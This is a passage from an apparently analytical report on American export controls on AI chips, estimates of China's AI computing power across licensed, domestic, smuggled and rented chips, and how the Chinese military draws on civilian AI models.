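Z.AI, also called Zhipu, seems to depend on chips outside China too. It had planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026. One of Reuters' sources said that the company later hoped to finish training and release the model by the end of the year, but that the new American restrictions could delay it until early 2027 or later. The restrictions could hardly delay the training if all of Z.AI's chips were in China. The same source also blamed an earlier delay on American companies becoming better at preventing distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the answers of a stronger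 one.

GLM-5.5 has roughly 3 trillion parameters. Training takes about six operations per parameter for each word, two to make the prediction and four to work backwards through the correction. Many large models use only a fraction of their parameters for any one word. If GLM-5.5 uses 150 billion and trains on 30 trillion words, the total is

6 × 150 billion × 30 trillion = 2.7 × 10²⁵ operations

An H200 performs about 990 trillion 16-bit operations a second at its peak, and a well-run cluster might average 40% of that. At this rate, 10,000 H200s would take about 79 days to train such a model. Z.AI has not published the two assumed figures, so the real time could easily be several times longer or shorter. But a company that trains such a model abroad needs thousands of chips for months.

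Chinese companies also need chips to run their finished models. The Business Times cites a *New York Times* report that a company called Speedmatrix operated Nvidia chips for Alibaba in Johor, the Malaysian state next to Singapore, at a data centre owned by a third company, YTL. Johor would be a sensible place to serve Alibaba's customers in Southeast Asia, but the chips could equally well train models for use in China.

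### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) filed its rule on remote access on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Unusually, the Treasury and the National Security Council, not BIS, wrote the rule and directed its release, according to the bureau's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, calls it the first policy response to the scandal that had just led Jensen Huang to resign as Nvidia's chief executive. The scandal may have affected the timing, but Wiley Rein calls the rule "long-awaited", so officials had probably been working on it for some time.

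The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) now requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer an advanced chip when the seller knows it will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-headquartered companies "significant" computing power. The rule applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and it also covers companies from Macau and other countries under an American arms embargo. Under export law, a seller who is aware of a high probability that a chip will go to such a data centre counts as knowing it. BIS reviews applications case by case, without a presumption that it will refuse them.

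"Significant" means a combined TPP of more than 12 million. An H200 has a TPP of 15,832, so 758 of them exceed the limit. If a B300 counts as 3.54 H200s, about 215 B300s, or 27 eight-chip servers, exceed it. Renting a B300 cost $7.19 an hour in late November, according to an index that The Business Times cites. At that price, a Chinese company could rent chips up to the limit for about $13.5 million a year.

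In the GLM-5.5 example, 757 H200s would need nearly three years to do the training that 10,000 could do in 79 days, so a company below the limit could not train a model of that size in any useful time. The limit constrains running such a model much less. Stored at one byte per parameter, the model takes up 3,000 gigabytes, which fits in the memory of three eight-chip H200 servers. A company could run about 30 copies below the limit, each serving many users at once.

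BIS anticipated that a developer might rent 757 chips in each of a dozen data centres and train across all of them. Morrison Foerster explains that the limit applies to a single data centre or to "linked data centers", which are networked to share resources and work as a unified whole. The chips in a training run must exchange results constantly, and a network that allowed this would probably make the sites linked. Separate sites that each run finished models for their own users might not count as linked, so this part of the rule also restricts training more than it restricts running finished models.

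A data centre operator can cross the limit after buying its chips. If an operator in Thailand fills a new cluster with Thai customers and later rents it to Moonshot, it then needs a licence, even if it was not a party to the original export. Operators that were already serving Chinese companies above the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Those that continue without one will "face future export restrictions".

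The threat of losing access to Nvidia chips mainly deters operators that plan to keep buying them. An operator that already has all the chips it needs might decide that two or three more years of rent from Chinese firms are worth the risk.

BIS also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whoever the operator's customers are. It chose these countries because of the risk of diversion, and can add others. Companies with an American parent are exempt if the exporter reports the shipments. A Malaysian cloud company that serves only Malaysian hospitals therefore needs a licence, while an American competitor there does not. The exemption makes sense if BIS trusts American companies more or can punish them more easily, but it also gives those companies a commercial advantage. BIS warned that governments that tolerate evasion could face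 import restrictions or tighter chip controls.

Companies have until 19 January 2027 to comment on the rule, and BIS may revise it afterwards.

### What Nvidia and its sellers did

Nvidia had begun to limit this business before the government acted. *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (Stan, 2026) relays a *Financial Times* report that the company was telling data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tells data center operators to limit business from Chinese customers* describes the limit as global. Udinmwen quotes one reaction that "It will definitely hurt business". The limit would hurt business only if some providers were getting, or expected to get, more than half of theirs from Chinese customers.

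A percentage limit restricts small providers more than large ones. A company with 10,000 H200s could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese firms, more than six times the number the government would allow without a licence two weeks later. A company with 1,000 could rent out only 490, which is within the government's limit. Nvidia's policy also lets a provider take on more Chinese business whenever it finds more customers elsewhere, so the policy would reduce a provider's dependence on China without necessarily reducing China's computing power.

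*Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) cites a CNBC report that, after the rule came out, some sellers were refusing to supply companies that rent out AI chips if any of the capacity would go to Chinese firms. This goes much further than the rule requires, but a complete ban is simpler and safer for a seller than checking how much computing power each customer rents to Chinese companies.

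The Business Times reports that data centres in Asia have been looking for American clients to replace Chinese ones. Rental prices for the B300 fell by 7% between the end of October and late November, from $7.72 an hour to $7.19. The fall is consistent with Chinese customers leaving, but a single month's change could also come from new supply. If their departure was the cause, the small size of the fall suggests that other customers are quickly taking up the capacity.

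### Controlling the chip instead of the service

BIS controls the chip and makes the licence depend on how the data centre will use it, but it has not declared that selling computing time is an export. Wiley Rein concludes that the rule narrows BIS's old position on cloud computing without entirely overturning it. Controlling the chip works best before it is sold or moved, and is less effective for chips already installed abroad, such as those that have been in a Johor data centre since 2024. This may be why BIS threatens to cut off future supplies to the owners of existing data centres.

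The Remote Access Security Act would give BIS firmer legal authority over remote access by extending the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the source of most of the bureau's powers, to cover it. The House passed the bill in January 2026 by 369 to 22. It is not one of the three chip-export bills that negotiators put into the annual defence bill in December, so it probably still needs its own Senate vote.

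### Whether renting is safer than selling

Some people favor renting chips to Chinese firms over selling them because the provider keeps control. A cloud company can close an account in minutes, but nobody can shut off an H200 that is already in Shenzhen. The provider can also see how many chips a customer is using and for how long, and a government on good terms with Washington can ask for those records. Events in November 2026 support this argument, since within ten days of a new rule, sellers were turning away providers with Chinese customers and Z.AI's plans were in doubt. BIS has no comparable way to act on the H200s it licensed for delivery to China.

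But a rented chip does the same calculations as one in China, and its owner can't take back a finished model. At one byte per parameter, a 3-trillion-parameter model is a 3-terabyte file, which a customer could copy to Beijing in 40 minutes over a 10-gigabit-per-second line. Closing the customer's account the next day would not affect that copy. Cutting off access is more useful against a company that needs chips every day to answer its users. The November limit is still most restrictive for training, with good reason, because the government has to act before a model is trained.

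The provider also usually can't tell what a customer's model is for. It can often distinguish training from serving, because a training run keeps thousands of chips exchanging data with one another, while a public service handles many small requests from outside. But training a commercial recommender system, which BIS has exempted, involves much the same kind of traffic between chips as training a language model, so the provider may have to rely on the customer's word. Intermediaries make it harder still to know how the chips are used. In the arrangement reported in Johor, YTL owned the building, Speedmatrix ran the chips and Alibaba used them. If Alibaba then sold computing time to others, YTL would be three steps away from the final user.

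The limit of 12 million TPP is generous for military users. PLA units and defence universities rent computing time inside China under contracts that, where known, are small, and a foreign provider could supply Chinese customers with 94 servers of eight H200s each and remain under the limit. Separate American controls cover weapons and military-intelligence uses, but they depend on the provider knowing the purpose, and a university that rents eight chips for a "simulation" does not have to give details.

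## How much computing power reaches China

Chinese companies get computing power from licensed imports, Chinese-made chips, smuggled chips, and chips they use in other countries. Nobody publishes a reliable total. To build one, an analyst has to estimate the number of chips in each channel, convert the counts to a common unit, add them up, and work out how far off the total could be.

### Converting different chips to one unit

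Counting chips is misleading because some are much faster than others. The research group Epoch AI estimates that Huawei will make 1.5 million AI chips in 2026 and Nvidia 5.9 million. Huawei would make about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, but they would provide less than 4% as much computing power.

Analysts avoid this problem by expressing every chip as a fraction of a standard one. They convert a chip to B300-equivalents by dividing its TPP by the B300's, about 56,000. An H200 counts as 0.28 of a B300, so 3.54 H200s equal one B300. The same method works for memory speed but gives very different results.

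| Chip | TPP | B300-equivalents by TPP | Memory speed (gigabytes per second) | B300-equivalents by memory speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia B300 | about 56,000 | 1 | 8,000 | 1 |
| Nvidia H200 | 15,832 | 0.28 | 4,800 | 0.60 |
| Nvidia H20 | 2,368 | 0.04 | 4,000 | 0.50 |
| Huawei Ascend 910C | about 12,400 | 0.22 | 3,200 | 0.40 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 8,000 | 0.14 | 1,600 | 0.20 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 8,000 | 0.14 | 4,000 | 0.50 |

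*How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from the newsletter ChinaTalk, estimates that Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million Nvidia H20s before the United States restricted them in April 2025. Those chips equal about 63,000 Nvidia B300s by total processing performance, the better guide for training models, and about 750,000 by memory speed, the better guide for running them.

Neither conversion accounts for software. In one test that Epoch cites, the same Nvidia rack produced 1,920 word fragments per second per chip with one program for running models and 9,228 with another. Huawei's software is less mature than Nvidia's, so TPP probably overstates the performance of Huawei's chips relative to Nvidia's.

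The B300's TPP of 56,000 also depends on arithmetic precision, since it is based on the chip's speed on 4-bit numbers. On 8-bit numbers, which are more common in training, the B300 is only about 2.5 times as fast as an H100 or H200, which calculate at the same speed. Epoch and ChinaTalk compare chips at 8 bits and give their totals in H100-equivalents. The conversions below divide those totals by 3.54. Dividing by 2.5 instead would make the results about 40% higher.

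### A forecast for 2026, and the H200s that arrived

Erich Grunewald, who co-wrote the study of ways to verify chip exports, forecast that China would acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents in 2026, with a 90% range of 150,000 to 600,000. He expected about 60% of the total (192,000) to be licensed H200s and about 25% (80,000) to be Huawei's Ascend chips. The remaining 15% or so (48,000) combined smuggled chips with other Ascends made illegally outside China through intermediaries. He counted only chips that Chinese buyers would own, so the forecast includes smuggled chips but not rented ones.

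At 3.54 H200s per B300, 192,000 B300-equivalents would be about 680,000 H200s, but far fewer have reached China. Nvidia's licensed sales there came to about $3.3 billion over the two quarters to 25 October, enough for about 95,000 to 130,000 H200s at $25,000 to $35,000 each. Reports of deliveries suggest a lower number, since they describe "several" internet companies with 10,000 chips each, which might mean only 30,000 in total. A reasonable middle figure is 90,000 H200s, or about 25,000 B300-equivalents. That number may not grow soon, because in November Nvidia had no plans to resume shipments, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026).

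Replacing Grunewald's 192,000 with 25,000 reduces his total to 153,000, near the bottom of his range.

He seems to have been about right on how many H200s Nvidia would supply but wrong on how many Beijing would let in. AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026), a Reuters story, cites two people who said that about 600,000 H200s were waiting in Hong Kong. Adding the 90,000 already delivered would bring the total to 690,000, almost exactly what the forecast implies. If Beijing approved the whole stockpile, China would gain another 169,000 B300-equivalents, more than the licensed H200s, Huawei chips and smuggled chips in the reduced forecast combined.

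The stockpile is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's accounts, though. At the same prices, 600,000 chips would cost $15 billion to $21 billion, several times the licensed sales Nvidia has reported. Nvidia may not record a sale until the buyer takes delivery, or the sources may have the number of chips wrong.

Beijing may never admit most of these chips. The same story cites a July report that Beijing might approve fewer than 200,000 in total. James (2026), in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*, adds that most of each company's American-licensed allowance must stay outside the mainland. Some H200s sold to Chinese companies may therefore end up in foreign data centres, where the companies can still use them but the chips don't count as imports.

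Grunewald's forecast also leaves out Nvidia's weaker RTX Pro 5500 graphics card, which needs no licence. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered more than three million of them, according to BNN Bloomberg's *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026). A card sold without a licence must have a TPP below 4,800, so three million would add at most 257,000 B300-equivalents. But Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia can only fulfill 1% of China’s massive $70 billion GPU order* relays a report that Nvidia can supply only about 1% of Chinese demand. At roughly $11,700 a card, 1% of $70 billion would buy about 60,000 cards, which is at most about 5,000 B300-equivalents, or about a fiftieth of the total for all three million.

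### Chinese-made chips

Epoch's estimate for Huawei is much higher than Grunewald's. It breaks down the 1.5 million chips by where their memory comes from:

- 750,000 Ascend 950PRs with slower memory that a Chinese company can supply
- 430,000 Ascend 910Cs with foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier
- 240,000 Ascend 950DTs with Chinese high-bandwidth memory, the fast type that leading AI chips use
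- 80,000 Ascend 950DTs with newly smuggled memory

Epoch puts their combined computing power at 880,000 H100-equivalents, or 249,000 B300-equivalents. That is three times Grunewald's 80,000 and well above the 62,000 to 160,000 that the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, gave for Huawei's output in 2026.

The 950PR could account for most of the difference. Without it, Epoch's total would be 142,000, within the institute's range. Whether to count these chips fully depends on their use. Their memory is less than half as fast as the H20's, so they are adequate for processing a long document but slow at generating the answer.

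Earlier forecasters also underestimated how many chips Huawei would make. In *China's AI Chip Deficit*, the Council on Foreign Relations assumed 800,000 for 2025 and called that very aggressive because it was double the highest public estimate. Epoch now believes Huawei made that many. The council's main conclusion holds up better. It calculated that even two million chips in 2026 would give Huawei only about 4% of Nvidia's computing power.

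Some much higher figures are for dies, the pieces of silicon that do the calculating, rather than finished chips. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* estimates that SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, could make tens of millions of Ascend dies a year if it used all its advanced capacity for them. But each Ascend 950 needs two working dies and memory, and the shortage of memory limits how many chips Huawei can finish. Finished chips provide no computing power until they are installed, so production is an upper limit on what Chinese companies installed that year.

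Other Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Cambricon, also make AI chips. Epoch estimates that Huawei makes about 80% of China's AI chips, measured by computing power. If that share holds in 2026, the other companies will add about 62,000 B300-equivalents.

### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates smuggling in two ways. The first method starts with chips that prosecutors or journalists say smugglers diverted, or that seem to be missing, which total about 280,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch reduces this figure to allow for false allegations and failed attempts, then raises it on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light, which gives 530,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The second method multiplies the number of sellers in China by how much each one sells, which gives about 700,000.

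Both methods are meant to count the same chips, because a smuggled chip has to leave a legitimate supply chain and then find a buyer. Adding the results would count every chip twice. Epoch instead takes an average weighted toward the first method, which gives an estimate of 660,000, with a 90% range of 290,000 to 1.6 million.

Some chips may still be counted twice in the list of cases. About 90% of the list's total comes from the Super Micro prosecution and from chips missing from the data centres of Megaspeed, the Singapore company. In April 2026 Epoch treated these as separate cases because Super Micro's main buyer appeared to be a company other than Megaspeed. Prosecutors have since alleged that the Super Micro defendants acted partly for Megaspeed. If every missing Megaspeed chip was also counted in the Super Micro case, the list's total would fall by about 40%.

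A single case can also change these estimates a great deal. ChinaTalk raised its estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100-equivalents after the Super Micro charges became public. Epoch estimates 480,000 for the same year.

Trade statistics provide a check that doesn't depend on smugglers getting caught. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. At the $35,000 per chip that Greg Lui allegedly paid, the $3.2 billion difference would buy about 90,000 chips. Countries' trade figures often disagree for innocent reasons, but this gap is very large.

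Nobody has published a comparable estimate for 2026. If smugglers moved as many chips in 2026 as Epoch estimates they did in 2025, they added 136,000 B300-equivalents, nearly three times what Grunewald allowed for smuggled chips and foreign-made Ascends together. The arrests may have reduced the flow. By the end of October, sellers in China were asking more than 6 million yuan for an eight-chip H200 server, about three times the price a year earlier. The increase could mean that fewer chips were getting through or that more people wanted them, so it doesn't show whether smuggling grew.

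### The recalculated total

The first row below is Grunewald's forecast. The other rows are calculations that replace or add one part at a time. Figures are in thousands of B300-equivalents.

| Step | H200s | Huawei | Other Chinese chipmakers | Smuggled chips | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald's forecast | 192 | 80 | not included | 48, including Ascends made abroad | 320 |
| Use reported H200 deliveries | 25 | 80 | not included | 48 | 153 |
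| Use Epoch's estimate for Huawei | 25 | 249 | not included | 48 | 322 |
| Add other Chinese chipmakers | 25 | 249 | 62 | 48 | 384 |
| Assume as much smuggling as in 2025 | 25 | 249 | 62 | 136 | 472 |

The third row nearly matches the original forecast, but only by coincidence. Grunewald expected most of the computing power to come from H200s, but in the recalculated version most comes from Huawei. The third and fourth rows may count some foreign-made Ascends twice, because Epoch's Huawei total could include them. The last row doesn't have this problem, because Epoch's smuggling estimate covers only foreign companies' chips.

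Each part of the 472,000 has its own range. H200s account for about 8,000 to 37,000. Smuggled chips account for 53,000 to 364,000, based on Epoch's 2025 range. Chinese production could be as low as 177,000 if the 950PRs arrive late or go unsold, or as high as 487,000 if Huawei reaches 6% of Nvidia's computing power, the most that Epoch considers plausible.

The three low figures add up to 238,000 and the three high ones to 888,000. That range is too wide, because the estimates are unlikely all to be wrong in the same direction. Epoch and ChinaTalk instead use simulations, which pick a random value for each uncertain quantity, add up the results and repeat this many times (200,000 in ChinaTalk's case). The range comes from the spread of the totals.

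There is also a shortcut for errors that don't depend on each other. One squares the distance from each middle figure to its high figure, adds the squares and takes the square root. In thousands,

√(12² + 176² + 228²) ≈ 288

so the upper end is about 760,000. The same calculation with the low figures gives about 310,000. The errors here are not fully independent, though, because a shortage of licensed chips makes smuggling more profitable. The range also leaves out the choice of conversion. At 2.5 H200s to a B300, the middle figure would be about 670,000.

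For comparison, a single campus that Oracle has been building for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, will have more than 300,000 B300-equivalents. China's 472,000 would be spread across many owners and several kinds of chips that don't work well together.

### Chips used abroad

Those figures exclude the chips that Chinese companies use in other countries. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies could use about 1.03 million H100-equivalents abroad, or 290,000 B300-equivalents (range 170,000 to 510,000). The largest part of that estimate is a cluster that Oracle runs for ByteDance in Johor. Grunewald thought that ByteDance and Oracle's largest cluster, in Southeast Asia, might reach 250,000 B300-equivalents by the summer of 2026. If it did, ChinaTalk's total for all companies is probably now too low.

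The supply of chips available to rent would allow for a higher figure than ChinaTalk's estimate. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* estimates that about 9 million of the roughly 20 million H100-equivalents sold from 2022 to 2025 are available to rent. ChinaTalk's estimate would be about 11% of those 9 million.

The delay in sending data over long distances does not seem to prevent Chinese companies from using large clusters of these chips for large-scale training, though ChinaTalk cites it as a reason to doubt that they can. The chips in a training run exchange data mainly inside the data centre, and a delay of a tenth of a second in progress reports to an engineer in Beijing does not matter. American limits on large rentals, in force since November 2026, are a more important obstacle.

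### Total stock and annual supply

ChinaTalk's figures cover all the chips that Chinese companies had accumulated by about the end of 2025, whereas the recalculated figure of 472,000 covers one year's supply.

| Source of the stock | H100-equivalents | B300-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 130,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 128,000 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 255,000 |
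| Chips used abroad | 1,026,000 | 290,000 |
| Total | about 2.8 million | about 800,000 |

ChinaTalk's 90% range for the total is 1.8 million to 4.8 million H100-equivalents. A colleague separately estimated how much computing power China would need to train and run its models, and the two methods agreed on roughly 2.5 to 2.8 million, according to ChinaTalk's *No Jensen, Not All Compute is Created Equal*. One of ChinaTalk's readers pointed to a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025 (a petaflop is a thousand trillion operations a second). If the official meant 16-bit operations, as Chinese statistics usually do, that equals about 1.6 million H100s, close to ChinaTalk's estimate of 1.8 million for chips inside China. But ChinaTalk doesn't subtract chips that have worn out, so the number still working could be lower.

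China's stock of 2.8 million H100-equivalents took about six years to accumulate, and more than a third of it is abroad. It equals about 12% of the 23 million H100-equivalents that Epoch expects from Nvidia in 2026, but that doesn't mean China gets 12% as much computing power each year as Nvidia makes.

Estimates of China's share of the world's AI computing power also depend on which channels they include. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* puts Chinese companies' share at just over 5% at the end of 2025. ChinaTalk's total is about 14% of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold worldwide. The two estimates are compatible because Epoch's leaves out smuggled chips, rented chips and chips from the smaller Chinese chipmakers.

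### Comparison with American computing power

The Institute for Progress estimates that American companies will produce 6.89 million B300-equivalents in 2026. Epoch's figure for Nvidia alone converts to about 6.5 million. China's calculated 472,000 is about 7% of the institute's estimate, with a range of 4.5% to 11% (310,000 to 760,000). Huawei's 249,000 is less than 4%.

However, the 6.89 million figure for American production includes chips for customers in Europe and the Gulf, H200s sold to China, and chips smuggled there. If the H200s and smuggled chips count toward China's total instead, everyone else gains about 14 times as much computing power as China in 2026. If Chinese companies also began using 250,000 B300-equivalents abroad that year, counting those toward China's total would lower the ratio to about nine to one.

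The Institute for Progress expected the United States to gain 31 times as much computing power as China in 2026 if China received no American chips, legally or through smuggling. It expected that ratio to fall below four to one if Washington allowed sales of the B30A, a cut-down Blackwell chip that Nvidia proposed for China. Sales on that scale would have changed the balance much more than all the smuggling Epoch estimates.

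The difference in installed computing power is also large. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's total at about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, nearly as much as ChinaTalk's estimate for all the AI chips in China.

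## What the military gains from civilian AI

The PLA can benefit from AI chips without owning any, by using models that civilian companies train on them. A company has to sell or publish its model, and a military unit or contractor then has to adapt it to a military task.

### From a commercial data centre to a military network

The evidence for the first step is good. McFaul and Bresnick found that the PLA has asked for models from several leading Chinese developers, and that many of those developers, including DeepSeek, trained them on American-designed chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP says DeepSeek reportedly used more than 60,000 Nvidia chips and may have evaded export controls to get them. That second-hand number is a poor guide to how many chips any one model needed, because developers also use chips to test ideas and serve customers. But DeepSeek has said it trained V3,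 the basis of its best-known model, on Nvidia H800s.

Newer models are harder to trace to American hardware. DeepSeek has adapted its V4 model to Huawei's processors, and Zhipu reportedly trains on Huawei chips, though it also seems to depend on chips abroad. A model that the PLA adopts in 2027 may depend much less on Nvidia chips than one it adopted in 2025.

McFaul and Bresnick believe that commercial laboratories develop China's most capable models. The Chinese government doesn't appear to be training rival models of its own. In its December 2025 report to Congress, the Pentagon also credited China's "commercial and academic AI sectors" with narrowing the gap with American language models in 2024 (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2025).

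The second step usually costs the PLA nothing. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026) finds that most Chinese laboratories publish their models' parameters, and that other developers have made more than 100,000 variants of Alibaba's Qwen models. A PLA unit can download these models just as anyone else can. If it runs one on a network with no internet connection, the developer never learns who is using the model or for what. The unit can also remove the safeguards that make a model refuse dangerous requests, which the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) says takes a few thousand dollars' worth of computing power.

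Chinese developers may start to share their models less freely. The committee notes that some new licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to the most advanced models. Neither change would do much to limit the Chinese military's access to those models.

The PLA may also deal with developers directly. According to IANS's *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026), a joint investigation by the two House committees found that people associated with a PLA cyber-intelligence bureau had visited Zhipu's Beijing headquarters several times, most recently in August 2026. The investigators had "moderate confidence" that the visits indicated a channel between the bureau and the company. They did not say what anyone discussed.

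The last step, adapting the model for military use, is mostly ordinary software work. A contractor installs the model on servers inside a military network, connects it to the unit's documents or sensors, perhaps trains it further on military data, and builds a program around it for a particular job. Private firms have won most of the PLA's contracts for tools based on DeepSeek, according to the Jamestown Foundation's *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems*. One of the largest contracts went to Shanxi 100 Trust, which builds its computers mainly around Huawei's processors. The military can therefore use a model that was trained on American chips without needing American chips to run it.

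### What PLA units have asked for

McFaul and Bresnick reviewed requests for models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and iFlytek, a company known for speech recognition and translation. The House investigators also found requests for models from Zhipu, Moonshot and MiniMax.

| Date | What the unit wanted | Models named |
|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | A model for an office network, to adapt for local use | Zhipu's GLM |
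| March 2025 | A cyber range in Anhui province | DeepSeek and others |
| May 2025 | Sixteen H100s for research on radar and infrared modelling | DeepSeek-70B, Qwen-32B |
| August 2025 | Translation, document writing, and analysis of flight paths and images | DeepSeek |
| Not given | A command system for a cluster of unmanned vehicles | DeepSeek |
| Not given | A model to use with "psychological attack" and propaganda systems | DeepSeek |
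| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | DeepSeek, Qwen |
| May 2026 | Software development and AI agents on a network without internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax |
| July 2026 | Help with medical records and clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen |

A cyber range is a practice network on which staff can attack and defend computers without harming real ones. The Anhui unit wanted the language model to support "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration", which presumably means finding weaknesses in a system and breaking in. The House investigators cite a notice of 10 July that uses the same two phrases. The PLA may have reissued one request, so these may not be two separate projects.

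Reuters found DeepSeek in a dozen PLA tenders from 2025 and Qwen in only one (BusinessWorld). The Taipei Times (2025) version of the same story adds Jamestown's finding that DeepSeek notices became more frequent during the year. By 2026, some units were naming several model families in one notice. A buyer that can use any of four models would lose little if Washington crippled only DeepSeek.

These notices are a tiny part of the PLA's purchasing. Jamestown found dozens that named DeepSeek over six months, on a website that posts around 25,000 notices a day.

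The PLA also wants other kinds of AI besides language models. Probasco and colleagues examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests from 2023 and 2024, many for much narrower tools. One recurring aim is to find American ships and submarines by combining data from sonar, satellites and other sensors. Another is to help officers make decisions, partly because the PLA's leaders don't fully trust the officers' judgement. One unit wanted to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles. Another asked for a deepfake system that could put one person's face on another's body, using a searchable library of video, audio and images, and text in at least ten languages. The researchers found no requests for major weapons systems, which the PLA presumably buys less openly.

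### Military-civil fusion in practice

China's leaders have tried to connect military and civilian industry for decades. From 1978, Deng Xiaoping encouraged military manufacturers to produce civilian goods. Hu Jintao introduced military-civil fusion in 2007, and under Xi Jinping the government has made it easier for civilian firms to compete for defence contracts.

*Pulling Back the Curtain on China's Military-Civil Fusion* (McFaul, Bresnick and Chou, 2025) examines who wins those contracts, using 2,857 AI-related award notices that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. It studies the 338 organisations that won at least two.

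| Type of supplier | Organisations | Disclosed value of contracts | Average contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-owned companies | 40 | $242.9 million | $747,000 |
| Companies that declare no state ownership | 243 | $100.8 million | $170,000 |
| Universities and research institutes | 55 | $43.4 million | $161,000 |

Eleven of the 15 organisations with the most contracts were state-owned companies or research institutions with defence links. The state electronics group CETC led with 90. Companies that declare no state ownership made up 72% of the repeat winners and won 764 contracts, more than either of the other groups, but they received only 26% of the disclosed money. Many civilian firms now win contracts, but the established defence industry still gets most of the large ones.

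iFlytek Digital was the only company without declared state ownership to win 20 or more contracts. It won exactly 20, including one for speech processing and translation and another for a system to support decisions. The company also shows how hard these categories are to apply. iFlytek, which has been on the Entity List since 2019, reportedly sold its shares in iFlytek Digital in 2021, but iFlytek executives were among the new owners. McFaul and colleagues relied on what companies say about themselves, and they warn that many supposedly private suppliers almost certainly have informal or hidden ties to the state.

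Civilian universities won contracts too. Tsinghua University, for example, won one for software that generates virtual targets for drones. Most of the universities and companies without declared state ownership are not under American sanctions.

The study probably understates how much the PLA gains from China's best-known AI developers. If a contractor downloads one of Alibaba's Qwen models for free and builds it into a command system, the award notice lists the contractor but may not mention Alibaba. The study also omits classified contracts.

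The disclosed sums are modest. The 2,090 notices that give a value total $535.5 million, an average of about $256,000, less than the $281,000 that Greg Lui allegedly paid for one server in the Earthmade smuggling case. But the PLA published 1,249 awards between May and December 2024, up 20% from 1,039 in the same months of 2023.

### How much computing power each use needs

Military AI covers tasks whose computing needs differ by a factor of many thousands.

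| Task | Example | Approximate need |
|---|---|---|
| Training a leading model | A model the size of Zhipu's GLM-5.5 | 10,000 H200s for 79 days |
| Adapting an existing model | Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 100 million more words | 16 H100s for two hours |
| Running a model | One copy of the same model | Two H100s |
| Simulating physics | Radar reflections from an aircraft | A few chips to several thousand |
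| Recognising objects on a drone | 30 images a second | Under 1% of an A100 |

The PLA appears to leave the training of leading models to companies. Its largest known contract, for 474 computers at the National University of Defense Technology, would give the university 3,792 chips at most. Those chips could train a 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion words in about seven weeks if they were H100s, or about five months if they were A100s. The result would be roughly equivalent to what Meta published for free in 2024. The university would have little reason to train such a model when it could download a better one.

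Running a model takes few chips if each person uses it only occasionally. Suppose 100,000 officers and analysts have access to a 70-billion-parameter model and 5% of them, or 5,000 people, are using it at any moment. An eight-chip H200 server has 1,128 gigabytes of memory. The model takes up 140 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, and if each conversation needs two gigabytes, the remaining memory can hold 494 conversations. Eleven servers, or 88 chips, could handle all 5,000 users.

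AI agents could change this, because they work without waiting for a person to type. If each of the 100,000 people had ten agents running all day, the PLA would need to run a million conversations at once, which would take about 2,025 servers and 16,200 chips. That is twice as many chips as all the visible military orders of the past seven years might total. The May 2026 notice shows that the PLA is already interested in agents.

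The usual ranking of AI chips doesn't hold for simulation. Engineers who calculate how air flows over a wing often need 64-bit numbers, because small rounding errors can spoil the result. The H100 performs about 34 trillion 64-bit operations a second without its tensor cores. Nvidia's much newer B300 has more than three times the H100's total processing performance but performs only about 1.3 trillion 64-bit operations a second, because Nvidia reduced 64-bit performance to make room for faster AI calculations. An H100 would therefore be more useful than a B300 to some weapons designers.

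Other military projects need computing power because they involve so much data. Probasco and colleagues found requests for extra storage and computing to support models of ocean noise, temperature and salinity. A navy needs these models to tell a submarine from its surroundings.

The AI models that run on weapons are small. A mid-sized object-recognition program might need 80 billion operations per image, or 2.4 trillion per second at 30 images a second. An A100 can perform 312 trillion per second, so a much cheaper chip on the drone is enough. Developers often make these small models by distilling a larger one. In a 2024 paper, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology described using distillation to shrink an image-processing model so that a drone could analyse video and support targeting after losing its radio link, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese military researchers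 tap US AI models to train defence systems* (2026). Advanced chips are useful for running the larger model in a data centre, but the drone doesn't need one.

### The request for sixteen H100s

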